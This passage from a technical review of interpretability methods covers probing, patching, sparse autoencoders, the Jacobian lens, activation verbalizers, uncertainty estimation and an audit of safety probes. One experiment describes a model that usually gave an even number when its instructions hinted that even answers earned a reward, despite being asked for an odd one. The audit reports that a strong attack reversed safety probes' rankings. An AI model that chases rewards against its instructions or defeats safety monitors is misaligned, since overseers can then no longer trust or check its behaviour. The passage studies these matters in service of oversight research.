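The choice of examples also affects what a reading measures. Noël found that word counts separated the study's test-like and ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.515 when the labels were shuffled. Almost any direction related to prompt format would separate such examples well.

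A better test uses texts whose wording points to the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) includes 220 such requests in a study of whether activations show what capabilities a request calls for. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B got all three parts of the label right for 60.45% of them, compared with 38.64% for word counts. On ordinary requests, the figures were 94.02% and 83.26%. The probe captures something that word counts miss, but its large drop in accuracy suggests that it also relies on wording.

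Shortcuts can also come from the way researchers collect data. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) gives the example of language exams, where students at different levels write about different assigned topics. A probe can then predict a student's level from the topic. If researchers split the essays at random, the same topics appear in training and testing, so the shortcut goes unnoticed. Researchers can expose it by testing the probe on a whole collection of essays held out from training.

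*Latent Undertow* (2026) tests probes for the intent behind a prompt on 29 datasets. With ordinary random splits, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 0.01. It rose to between 0.25 and 0.30 when the probes had to classify a dataset entirely absent from their training data. The choice of held-out dataset affected accuracy more than the type of probe did.

Holding out groups detects a shortcut but does not stop the probe from learning it. *CG-Probes* (2026), which grades patients' questions, therefore also pairs each training question with a higher-grade one on the same topic. The probe then has to distinguish the two by something other than topic.

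### Information the model uses

A reading can pass all of these controls even if the model never uses the information, so claims about use need an intervention.

One such intervention is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run to another. Researchers run the model on a source text and save the activation at some layer and position. They then run the model on a target text, replace the activation at the corresponding place with the saved one, and let the computation continue. If the output shifts towards what the source text would have produced, the activation at that place can influence the output.

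Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used both probing and patching to study how models write rhymes. They gave models a first line such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and let them write a rhyming second line. In the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models they tested, probes could predict the coming rhyme word from the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, which looks like planning. The probes did much better there than at the first word of the second line.

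The activation at the line break contains the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but patching it redirects only Gemma. When Ma and Rui replaced it with the activation from a poem with a different rhyme, Gemma switched to the new rhyme in 63% of samples, while the other two models almost never did. Those two switched when the patch was at the last word of the first line, so they seem to get the rhyme from that word when they need it. The 63% rate is uncertain (95% interval 48–78%) because the experiment used five pairs of prompts.

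Researchers can also remove information instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long review of interpretability research, describe how amnesic probing subtracts the part of an activation that lies along the probe's direction *w*:

h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

If removing part of a model's activations makes it do worse at a task, that part mattered. If nothing changes, the model may still use the information in that part, because it may have another copy. Méloux and colleagues give a minimal example in which two components *A* and *B* both copy an input *X*, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Setting just one of them to zero doesn't change the output, even though the output depends entirely on the two together.

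Even when a probe's direction affects behaviour, the parts of the activation that the probe weights most may not be the ones that cause the effect. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a trained dictionary called a sparse autoencoder to split the activations of Gemma-2-9B into features. They ranked the features once by alignment with a truth probe and once by influence on the model's true-or-false answers. The top 16 features in each ranking had only 2 in common. Removing features that ranked high in both flipped 13–27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only in alignment with the probe and 1% for random features.

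The gap was smaller on statements that played no part in choosing the features. Removing the shared features flipped 12.2% of the model's answers, compared with 8.5% for the features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random features. So the probe-only features still had some effect. Removing the shared features didn't make the model more honest. Of 90 flips in one set of 800 statements, 86 went from "true" to "false", regardless of whether the statement was true.

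A model may use information that a probe reads poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the activations for those objects influenced the answer even though probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, probes could read the count easily, but patching had no effect on the answer.

### When methods disagree

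Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, tested whether three small models represent an object's name after reading a description that doesn't mention it. The study covered 200 objects and compared three methods:

- Similarity measured whether the activation after the description was closer to the activation for the right name than to those for ten control names. A score of 1 means that the right name always came closest, and guessing gives 0.27. The best layers scored 0.73–0.91.
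- Patching inserted activations from the description into a prompt that described nothing, and measured how much more probable the name became. It had a clear effect in all three models.
- Patchscopes inserted the activation into a separate prompt and compared how probable the model then made each name as the next word. Its best scores were 0.29–0.35, close to guessing.

Cárdenas Piepereit set the success criterion in advance. It required patching and at least one of the other two methods to find the name in nearby layers. All nine combinations of model and description type met this criterion, but they could do so even if Patchscopes failed every time, so the result doesn't show what the failure means.

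The size of the patching effect depends heavily on the comparison. Halfway through the models' layers, patching in the activations of the whole description made the right name about 900 to 16 million times as probable as patching in those of an unrelated object's description. An effect this large is unsurprising, because patching in the whole description's activations is close to pasting in the description itself. When the comparison was a similar object's description, the right name was only about 2 to 47 times as probable.

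Patching the last position alone had almost no effect at that depth. Three-quarters of the way through the model, it made the right name about 100 times as probable as patching from an unrelated description did in Qwen2-0.5B, and the ratio was higher in the other two models. But compared with patching from a description of a similar object, it only about doubled the probability in two of the three models. Similarity scores also rose between these depths, from about 0.4 to 0.7–0.9.

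Two of the three methods, similarity and single-position patching, agree that information about the name builds up late at the last position. Patchscopes depends on the model interpreting an activation in an unfamiliar prompt, a weakness that Barez and colleagues also note. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent, although Cárdenas Piepereit leaves open which method is closest to what the model uses. The patching result shows that the activation can produce the name in an artificial prompt, but not that the model relies on that activation when naming things normally.

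Both of Cárdenas Piepereit's papers are small, single-author studies of models with at most 7 billion parameters. AI agents wrote and ran the code and drafted the text under the author's direction. The papers are more useful as examples of what controls can reveal than as evidence about language models in general.

### Standards for probing studies

Barez and colleagues recommend six standards:

- Report a control-task baseline.
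- Use the simplest probe that will do, and justify anything more complex.
- Test whether the information affects the output, with amnesic probing or activation patching.
- Report the trend across layers as well as the best layer.
- Keep claims that information is present separate from claims that the model uses it.
- Repeat the analysis with different random seeds and data splits.

They accept less evidence for a probe that only has to flag a problem, since it can do so even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. They still advise against judging a model's safety from probing results.

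The six standards don't include word-count baselines or held-out datasets, which would catch errors the standards could miss, such as the instability that random splits hid in *Latent Undertow*.

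## Readings made without labels: neurons, feature dictionaries, lenses and verbal descriptions

A probe needs labelled examples, so it can only detect what a researcher already thought to look for. Single neurons, sparse autoencoders, the Jacobian lens and verbalizers all give readings without labels. The first three give readings through fixed calculations, while a verbalizer describes an activation in sampled text, so its reading of the same activation can change between runs.

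| Tool | What it returns for one activation | What stays fixed | What can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | One number | The neuron itself, which is part of the model | Which neurons a researcher picks, and how they describe them |
| Sparse autoencoder | A few active features, with strengths | The trained dictionary | The features, if someone retrains the dictionary, and their names |
| Jacobian lens | A ranked list of words | One matrix per layer | The matrix, if someone computes it from other texts |
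| Verbalizer | A few short paragraphs | The verbalizer's weights and prompt | The wording and the claims, on every run |

When a method uses no labels, someone still has to decide what a neuron or feature stands for, and that interpretation can be wrong.

### Single neurons

The feed-forward step in each layer contains thousands of neurons. In many current language models, a neuron has two input vectors, *g* and *u*, and one output vector, *w*, all of them part of the model's weights. At each token position the neuron computes one number, *a*, and adds *a* times *w* to the residual stream:

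a = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h), where SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x))

SiLU works as a gate because its output is close to zero when g · h is well below zero. If g · h = 2 and u · h = −3, then *a* is 1.76 × −3, or about −5.3, so the neuron subtracts about 5.3 times *w*. If g · h were −5 instead, *a* would be only about 0.1.

Interpretability researchers largely gave up on interpreting individual neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread this evidence. In the last layer of an early image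 model, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of them were. Cammarata presents the general claim as a working hypothesis.

Some neurons look incoherent only because researchers described them by their inputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that fires on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more probable. An automated description based on the texts that trigger the neuron doesn't mention the name. The neuron makes "John" more probable only when *a* is negative, so a description of *w* that ignored the sign would get the neuron's effect backwards.

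In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The same neuron could still contribute different concepts in different texts. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. A model therefore rarely stores a fact in a single neuron.

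*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence, from a study of Qwen3.6-35B, a mixture-of-experts model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron values to zero in each forward pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Predicting the neuron's strong firings token by token undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing it.

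The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because random text is an easy comparison. The description "legal documents" would separate contracts from random web pages even if the neuron responded only to the word "hereby". The token-by-token result is better evidence, because the description must predict how strongly the neuron fires on each token, not just identify the topic.

The sparsity result also depends on the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, still well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues had to keep. But the number of neurons rose about twentyfold, so a complete reading of a large model's neurons may be longer than that of a small one, even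 if each neuron is easy to describe.

Neurons can be as useful as the alternatives even if some respond to more than one concept. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues reported that a model's computations can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with trained dictionaries.

Shone and Dunlap tested neurons as detectors in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions of them, and the words their output vectors promote. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A researcher who has good labels should therefore probably still train a probe. Neurons are more useful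 when no labelled examples exist, such as in a search for a behaviour nobody has seen before.

### Sparse autoencoders and their random seeds

Sparse autoencoders start from the assumption that neurons are the wrong units. They rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. In a basic version, the encoder first computes a list of feature strengths, *f*, and the decoder then adds up the dictionary vectors *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, each of length 1:

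f = ReLU(W(h − b) + c)

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most features can be off at any one time. Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *c* and the dictionary to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term measures how far the reconstruction ĥ is from the real activation. The second penalises active features, and λ sets the trade-off between the two. A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* strongest features. Both methods use only activations as training data.

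Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, showed that the method can find interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The training produces unlabeled directions, so, as with neurons, a person or another model has to look at the texts that most activate a feature and decide what they have in common.

The objective rewards accurate reconstructions with low total feature strength, and the features that achieve this need not match the concepts the model uses. Suppose legal text adds (1, 0) to an activation and French text adds (0, 1), so that French legal text gives (1, 1). A dictionary with one feature for each reconstructs this with strengths of 1 and 1, for a penalty of 2λ. Adding a third feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71) allows the same reconstruction with a single strength of 1.41, which lowers the penalty to 1.41λ. Training therefore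 favours a separate feature for French legal text even if the model treats "French" and "legal" independently.

There can also be several equally good dictionaries. Take three kinds of text with these activations:

| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
| Contract | (1, 0) |
| Court ruling | (0.5, 0.87) |
| News report | (−0.5, 0.87) |

If the dictionary has two features and only one may be active at a time, two of the three kinds of text have to share a feature. Contracts and rulings could share one halfway between them, which would look like "legal text", while news gets its own. Or rulings and news could share one, which would look like "reports of events", while contracts get their own. The total squared error is 0.5 either way, so which dictionary training finds depends on the random starting values. A researcher with the second dictionary would find no feature for legal text, even though the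 activations are the same.

Real dictionaries differ a lot when only the random seed changes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B with different seeds and found that about 30% of the features were shared. Dictionaries trained with a penalty on feature strengths were more stable than TopK ones.

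A trained dictionary gives the same readings whenever the activations are the same, so people who all download one dictionary won't see that its features depend on the training seed. For example, Tiwari and colleagues listed the 16 features most aligned with a truth probe, but they used one dictionary for Gemma-2-9B, and another seed might give a different list. A missing feature is especially weak evidence that the model lacks a concept. The obvious check on a claim about a particular feature is to train a second dictionary and look for a similar feature.

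### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, translates an activation into words from the model's vocabulary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) introduced it as a refinement of an older method, the logit lens.

The logit lens takes an activation from a middle layer and compares it directly with the stored vector for each vocabulary entry, as the model does after its last layer. This assumes that the numbers in an activation mean the same thing in the middle layer as in the last. The J-lens first estimates how the later layers would change the activation.

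It does so with a Jacobian, a table that records how much each number in the final vector changes when each number in the earlier activation changes by a tiny amount. For layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues average these tables:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average covers positions *t*, the same and all later positions *t*′, and 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text. This gives one matrix per layer. With *U* as the table of stored vocabulary vectors, the reading of an activation *h* is

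softmax(U · norm(J_ℓ h))

where "norm" is the model's usual rescaling before the last step. Sorting the results gives a ranked list of words.

A toy model with two numbers per activation shows what *J* does. Raising the first number at a middle layer by 1 raises the two final numbers by 0.2 and 0.8 on average. Raising the second number by 1 raises only the second final number, also by 1. The stored vector for "the" is (1, 0) and the one for "test" is (0, 1). For the activation (2, 0), the logit lens gives "the" a score of 2 and "test" a score of 0. The J-lens first multiplies the activation by *J*, which gives (0.4, 1.6), so "test" scores higher. The rankings differ because later layers usually turn the first number into something that promotes "test", and the logit lens doesn't account for that change.

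An activation may raise the probability of a word for reasons specific to one text. The lens averages over many texts, so the words high on its list are those that such an activation generally tends to make the model say, now or later. The activation may not have that effect in the text at hand, and showing that it does requires an intervention. Gurnee and colleagues ran several, including one that suppressed the part of the activations that the lens reads. The model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

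In one example, researchers ask Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, and the model only counts to five. At middle layers, the lens ranks "halfway" and "done" highly, though neither word appears in the prompt or the answer. "Thoughts" and "consciousness" also rank high there. In the last few layers, the next token of the answer replaces these words. The researchers chose which words to track, so the example shows that such words can rank high but not how often they do. The lens also ranks the whole vocabulary for any vector, even a random one, so someone who scans enough positions and layers will find some suggestive words by chance.

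With a fixed matrix, the same activation always produces the same list. Computing the matrix from different prompts would change it somewhat, but Gurnee and colleagues report that their qualitative results held when they varied the number of prompts and other details of the method.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens's lists are mostly noise. The basic version of the lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, so a concept that takes several tokens may show up only through related words. The vocabulary also has more entries than an activation has numbers, so no unique combination of word vectors adds up to a given activation. The ranked scores therefore don't show which words make up the activation.

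Shone and Dunlap used the same lens to interpret neurons. Feeding it a neuron's output vector *w* instead of an activation gives a list of the words the neuron promotes.

### How a verbalizer learns to describe activations

A verbalizer can express things that no single word or feature can, such as "the user is probably not a native English speaker". But nobody has a set of activations with correct descriptions to train it on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this problem with natural language autoencoders, in which they train two models together. One turns an activation into text, and the other has to recover the activation from that text alone.

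Both begin as copies of the model under study. A training step works like this:

1. The software takes an activation *h* from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, and rescales it to length 1.
2. It inserts *h*, multiplied by a fixed factor, into a fixed prompt in the place where the vector for one token would normally go. The prompt asks for an explanation of the vector.
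3. The verbalizer writes a description *z*, sampling each token at temperature 1, which means with the model's own probabilities.
4. The reconstructor, a copy that keeps only the layers up to the chosen one, reads *z* and outputs an estimate of *h*.

Training minimises the average squared error:

L = average of ‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

The reconstructor can learn this by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning because its output is a series of sampled words, and the error can't pass back through the sampling. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those that led to better reconstructions more probable.

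The score for the pair is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − mean‖²)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and a score of 0 is what the reconstructor would get by always outputting the average activation. The finished autoencoders scored 0.6–0.8. Training them takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement-learning stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips and raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71.

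This objective does not require *z* to be readable or true. In early experiments, some runs drifted into garbled text while the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this with a penalty during training and a preliminary stage in which both models learn from Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary text. The preliminary stage alone gives a score of 0.3–0.4.

The summaries affect how much a description can prove, because Claude writes them from the text without access to any activations. Claude's instructions are to say what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at that point, so the verbalizer starts by imitating one model's guesses about another model's thoughts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. A description may sound like a train of thought partly because of the summaries. Whatever reinforcement learning adds beyond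 the summaries is better evidence.

Shuffling the points in a description, paraphrasing it or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words rather than in a private code between the two models. On five tests with known answers, descriptions became more informative during training, though sometimes only a little. On one classification test, for example, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that read only the original text would probably do well on all five, so the tests show that training improves the descriptions, but not that a description contains anything beyond what is obvious from the text.

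Interventions are stronger evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a couplet's first line, which ended in "grab it". The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit, and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". They then rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation at the line break. When the addition was large enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This worked only about half the time, and some of the output was odd.

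The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the intervention may simply have promoted that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model had to give an odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a vector that increased odd answers more than a random vector did. The description therefore captured something about the reward that affected the choice of number. However, the model's behaviour changed with small details of the prompt and with rounding in the forward pass, and it did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public service.

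### Invented details and repeated descriptions

Two runs of the verbalizer can describe exactly the same activation differently. Greedy decoding would produce the same description each time, but it wouldn't make the description more accurate.

Collecting many descriptions of one activation reduces sampling noise, as it does for sampled answers, but uses a lot of compute because each description takes about 500 tokens. In the reward experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues averaged the vectors from five descriptions of the same activation and repeated this ten times with new descriptions.

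Repetition can't remove errors that the verbalizer makes consistently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that descriptions contain false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stays roughly flat during training. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out claims that could be compared with the original text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For example, the description for a text on Korean historical records included a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that doesn't appear in the text. Most false claims were at least related to the subject.

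Claims were more likely to be true if they also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim from a description also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this measure was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. The paper recommends reading descriptions for themes and giving more weight to a specific claim when it recurs.

Finding the same claim in descriptions of neighbouring tokens is different from finding it in repeated descriptions of one activation. Neighbouring activations come from almost the same text, so they often contain the same information, and a verbalizer with a fixed bias could make the same mistake at each of them. All these checks also apply only to claims about the text. A claim that the model is planning a rhyme can't be checked against the text, and nobody knows whether such claims are wrong more or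 less often than claims about the text.

Activation oracles are verbalizers that answer questions about an activation instead of describing it freely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some and found that rewording a question shifted the oracles' scores by around ten percentage points in either direction. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many of the oracles' apparent successes to text inversion, in which the oracle recovers nearby words from the activation and paraphrases them. On three tasks where text inversion couldn't help, oracles performed at or near chance. When asked to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem from activations that came before the answer, they gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was.

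### Can a description recover a calculation?

Language models can solve some maths problems in a single forward pass, without writing out any steps. A verbalizer that could recover those steps would reveal reasoning that doesn't appear in the text. A June 2026 test of the public natural language autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B found that they might sometimes recover such steps, but not reliably.

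The test used about 900 school competition problems. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and stated the new problem five times, which improves the models' accuracy a little. The model had to answer immediately. The verbalizer received only the activation from the last position before the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 then graded whether the verbalizer's description gave the model's answer, the method and the intermediate values, and whether these formed a coherent line of reasoning.

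Most of the problems were too hard for the models, so the results for the 123 easiest are the most informative. Gemma and Llama each got 45 of these right.

| What the description contains | Gemma, right | Gemma, wrong | Llama, right | Llama, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, somewhere | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| The model's answer, as the clear favourite | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
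| At least a hint of reasoning that could lead to the answer | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Something like a chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

In one of the clearest cases, the problem was to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The description of Gemma's activation included the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2. Such cases were rare, occurring in seven of the 45 problems (16%). The results for Qwen were much worse.

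Even when a verbalizer describes a correct chain of reasoning, the steps might not come from the model's calculation. If the verbalizer can recover the problem and the likely answer from the activation, it can fill in plausible steps between them. This would also explain why descriptions look better when the answer is right, since it is easier to generate plausible steps towards a correct answer than towards a wrong one.

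In a test of this possibility, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made up descriptions from the problem statement and examples of the style, without access to the activation. The reconstructor recovered the activation as well from the best of ten invented descriptions as from the real one, although a single invented description usually did worse. The real descriptions may still contain information about the calculation, but their reconstruction scores don't prove it.

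The reconstructions were also too coarse to show such details. For Qwen, the average direction of the activations across all the problems was more accurate than the autoencoder's reconstruction. When only the price of a can of soup changed within one problem, the average direction was more accurate for all three models.

This is compatible with the high scores on general text, because FVE depends on how varied the activations are. If the squared error is 0.3 and the variance across all kinds of text is 1, the score is 0.7. If the variance among maths problems is only 0.2, the same error gives 1 − 0.3/0.2 = −0.5, which is worse than always predicting the average activation for those problems. An autoencoder can therefore describe the subject of a text well but fail to distinguish 24 cents from 30.

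Wrong answers also test the descriptions, because a useful description should reveal the mistake. One problem asked for the smallest positive *n* for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The correct answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, a special kind of composite number, of which 561 is the smallest. Editing that mention out of the description and adding the resulting vector to the activation produced the right answer.

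But across 65 problems where a description seemed to contain a correctable error, the same intervention fixed 11 answers with the vector made from that description and 10 with a control vector made for a different problem. Almost any disturbance seems about as likely to push Gemma to the right answer, so the one success doesn't show that the description contained the cause of the mistake.

Some of the missing steps may not have been in the activation. The verbalizers read a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and the model may compute its answer in a later layer. In a small additional experiment, a probe at the last layer correctly predicted the first token of Gemma's answer about 80% of the time, but a probe at the verbalizer's layer did no better than always predicting "1".

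## Activation readings compared with sampled outputs and self-reports

The simplest way to predict a model's answer or estimate its confidence is to sample a few answers or look at its output probabilities. An activation reading is worth the trouble only if it adds information to these methods. Readings have the clearest advantage when someone needs an assessment before the model has written anything, and they may also help when a model is confidently wrong. On ordinary factual questions, output probabilities do about as well. Several large advantages reported for activation readings in published studies shrink when the comparison is fairer.

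### Uncertainty from many answers or from one pass

Suppose a model names the capital of Australia ten times. In various wordings, seven answers mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. Semantic entropy measures how widely the meanings are spread. Another model compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. If group *k* contains n_k of the *N* answers, then

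p_k = n_k / N

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

In this example H is about 0.80, using natural logarithms. If all ten answers mean the same thing, H is zero, even if every answer is "Sydney", so semantic entropy can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen et al., 2024) replaces the repeated sampling with a linear probe. The researchers still sample many answers to each training question to find out which questions have high semantic entropy, then train the probe to predict this from the activations of a single answer. The probe worked even on activations from before the first generated token, and it generalised better than probes trained directly on whether answers were correct. But it still predicts semantic entropy, so it should miss consistent mistakes too.

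A probe trained on correctness might detect incorrect answers. *The Confidence Manifold* tests this on TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives AUROC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to an answer being true when asked whether it is true.

| Model | P(True) | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
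| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

On three datasets of ordinary questions and factual claims, the advantage disappeared. For Qwen2-7B, P(True) scored 0.93–0.95, and a simple activation method, which checks whether an activation is closer to the average for correct or incorrect answers, scored 0.91–0.97. The paper's explanation for the difference is that a model confidently favors the wrong answer to a misconception question, so anything computed from its outputs reflects the mistake.

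The comparison on TruthfulQA is uneven in two ways. The probe was trained on labelled answers to the same kind of question, while the output methods had no such training. The models also read supplied correct and incorrect answers to each question instead of writing their own. Semantic entropy measures the spread of a model's own answers, so if each question gets a single value, that value can't be used to separate its correct answer from its incorrect one. A score near 0.5 would then be weak evidence of how well semantic entropy works in normal use.

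The probe may also have learned what distinguishes misconceptions from corrections in this dataset, rather than truth in general. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA scored 0.39–0.66 on the three ordinary datasets. On a fourth, HaluEval, they scored 0.18–0.47, although a probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. Training on several datasets raised the scores on unseen ones to 0.73–0.91 for instruction-tuned models. P(True) avoids this problem because it needs no labels.

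Results from different papers are harder to compare. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.879 on trivia questions for a trained single-pass probe, compared with 0.828 for an earlier method that samples several answers. It notes that the models and test procedures differ.

### How models represent their own entropy

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for a representation of output entropy inside the model. They grouped layer 21 activations by the entropy of the next-token probabilities and averaged each group. The averages formed an ordered curve, so an activation's position along it indicates how uncertain the model's next prediction will be. Pushing activations along the curve barely changed the output entropy, but a separate representation, of how surprising the latest input token was, did affect it. The curve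 therefore helps predict the model's uncertainty but doesn't seem to control it. Since the forward pass computes the output entropy anyway, reading it from a middle layer adds little for a single token.

Their other results complicate comparisons that use supplied text. For Llama-3.1-70B, the median entropy was 0.02 on its own chat answers and 1.74 on web text. Each of five models had lower entropy on its own answers than on any of the other four models' answers to the same prompts. The activation directions for entropy were also nearly unrelated between a model's own text and another model's text, even in the same chat format. A probe trained on supplied answers may therefore misread answers that the model writes itself. *The Confidence Manifold* uses supplied answers throughout and leaves freely written ones to future work.

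### Seventeen million word associations

With enough samples, researchers can reconstruct how a model relates thousands of words and compare the result with its activations. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) did this for eight models and 5,000 English nouns, using more than 17.5 million trials.

The researchers used two tasks from psychology. In forced choice, the model sees a cue word and 16 other nouns, and picks the two most closely related to the cue. After 313 trials, it has compared the cue with every other noun once. In free association, the model writes five words in response to the cue, and the researchers repeat this 126 times. Both tasks give about 630 responses per cue. Two cues count as similar if they receive similar responses, after correcting for responses that are common across all cues.

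The researchers then correlated these similarities with the similarities between the words' activations. The average correlation was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association. FastText, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, reached 0.20 without using the models.

Free association reveals less of a model's internal organisation than forced choice does, because its responses rarely overlap. A model might respond to "dog" with "leash" and "bark", and to "wolf" with "pack" and "howl", which makes the two animals look unrelated. In forced choice, all responses come from the same 5,000 nouns, and the model has to compare words with each other. The task therefore greatly affects how well answers reveal a model's internal organisation.

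Even forced-choice answers recover only part of the similarity structure in a model's activations. After more than 1.5 million trials per model, the correlation was 0.43, which corresponds to about 18% of the variance. The activations of the seven other models had a much higher correlation, 0.74, so much of what the activations contain here is common to language models in general. When Schiekiera and colleagues predicted activation similarities for new words from the other models' activations and two older language tools, adding both kinds of answers raised the explained variance only from 56.9% to 58.7%.

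The activation measure also depends on how the activations are read. Its correlation with forced choice was 0.35 when the researchers averaged each word's activations over 50 ordinary sentences, and 0.46 when the word appeared in the task's own instructions. A mismatch between answers and activations may therefore come from the choice of reading as well as from the answers. The researchers treat activations as the target to recover, but a low correlation doesn't show that activations are the better measure of what a word means to the model.

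### The Fujitsu audit of safety probes

A model can recognise a harmful request and refuse it, so a probe that detects harmful requests may be useless for predicting harmful replies. In an example from Li and colleagues at Fujitsu, a user asks Llama-3.1-8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence and the model declines. A probe for harmful requests correctly gave this prompt a high score, 0.998, and a probe for unsafe replies correctly gave it a low one, 0.069.

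The audit covers four families of instruction-tuned models and includes eleven tests. The first eight concern prediction, the ninth concerns attacks, and the last two concern causal claims.

| Test | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples really contrast the concept | Partial: 4 of 22 checks failed |
| Layer | The chosen layer lies 25–80% of the way through the model | Pass |
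| Shortcuts | Paraphrasing lowers AUROC by less than 15 points | Pass |
| Transfer | AUROC is at least 0.75 on new categories of harm | Pass |
| Length | Matching texts for length changes AUROC by at most 5 points | Partial |
| Natural text | AUROC is at least 0.70 on real conversations | Partial: 4 of 8 datasets tested |
| Input only | The probe beats the starting word vectors by at least 10 points | Pass |
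| Shuffled labels | AUROC falls to about 0.5 | Pass |
| Deliberate attack | None; the audit only reports the drop | No verdict, though a strong attack reversed the probes' rankings |
| Agreement | Three intervention methods give similar effect sizes | Fail for all four families |
| Specificity | Removing the probe's direction leaves other abilities intact | Partial: Llama passed, Qwen3 failed, two untested |

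The probes passed the shortcut test, but this may be weaker evidence than it seems because an obvious shortcut was still available. Some prompts contained item numbers that correlated with the labels, and the paraphrases kept these numbers.

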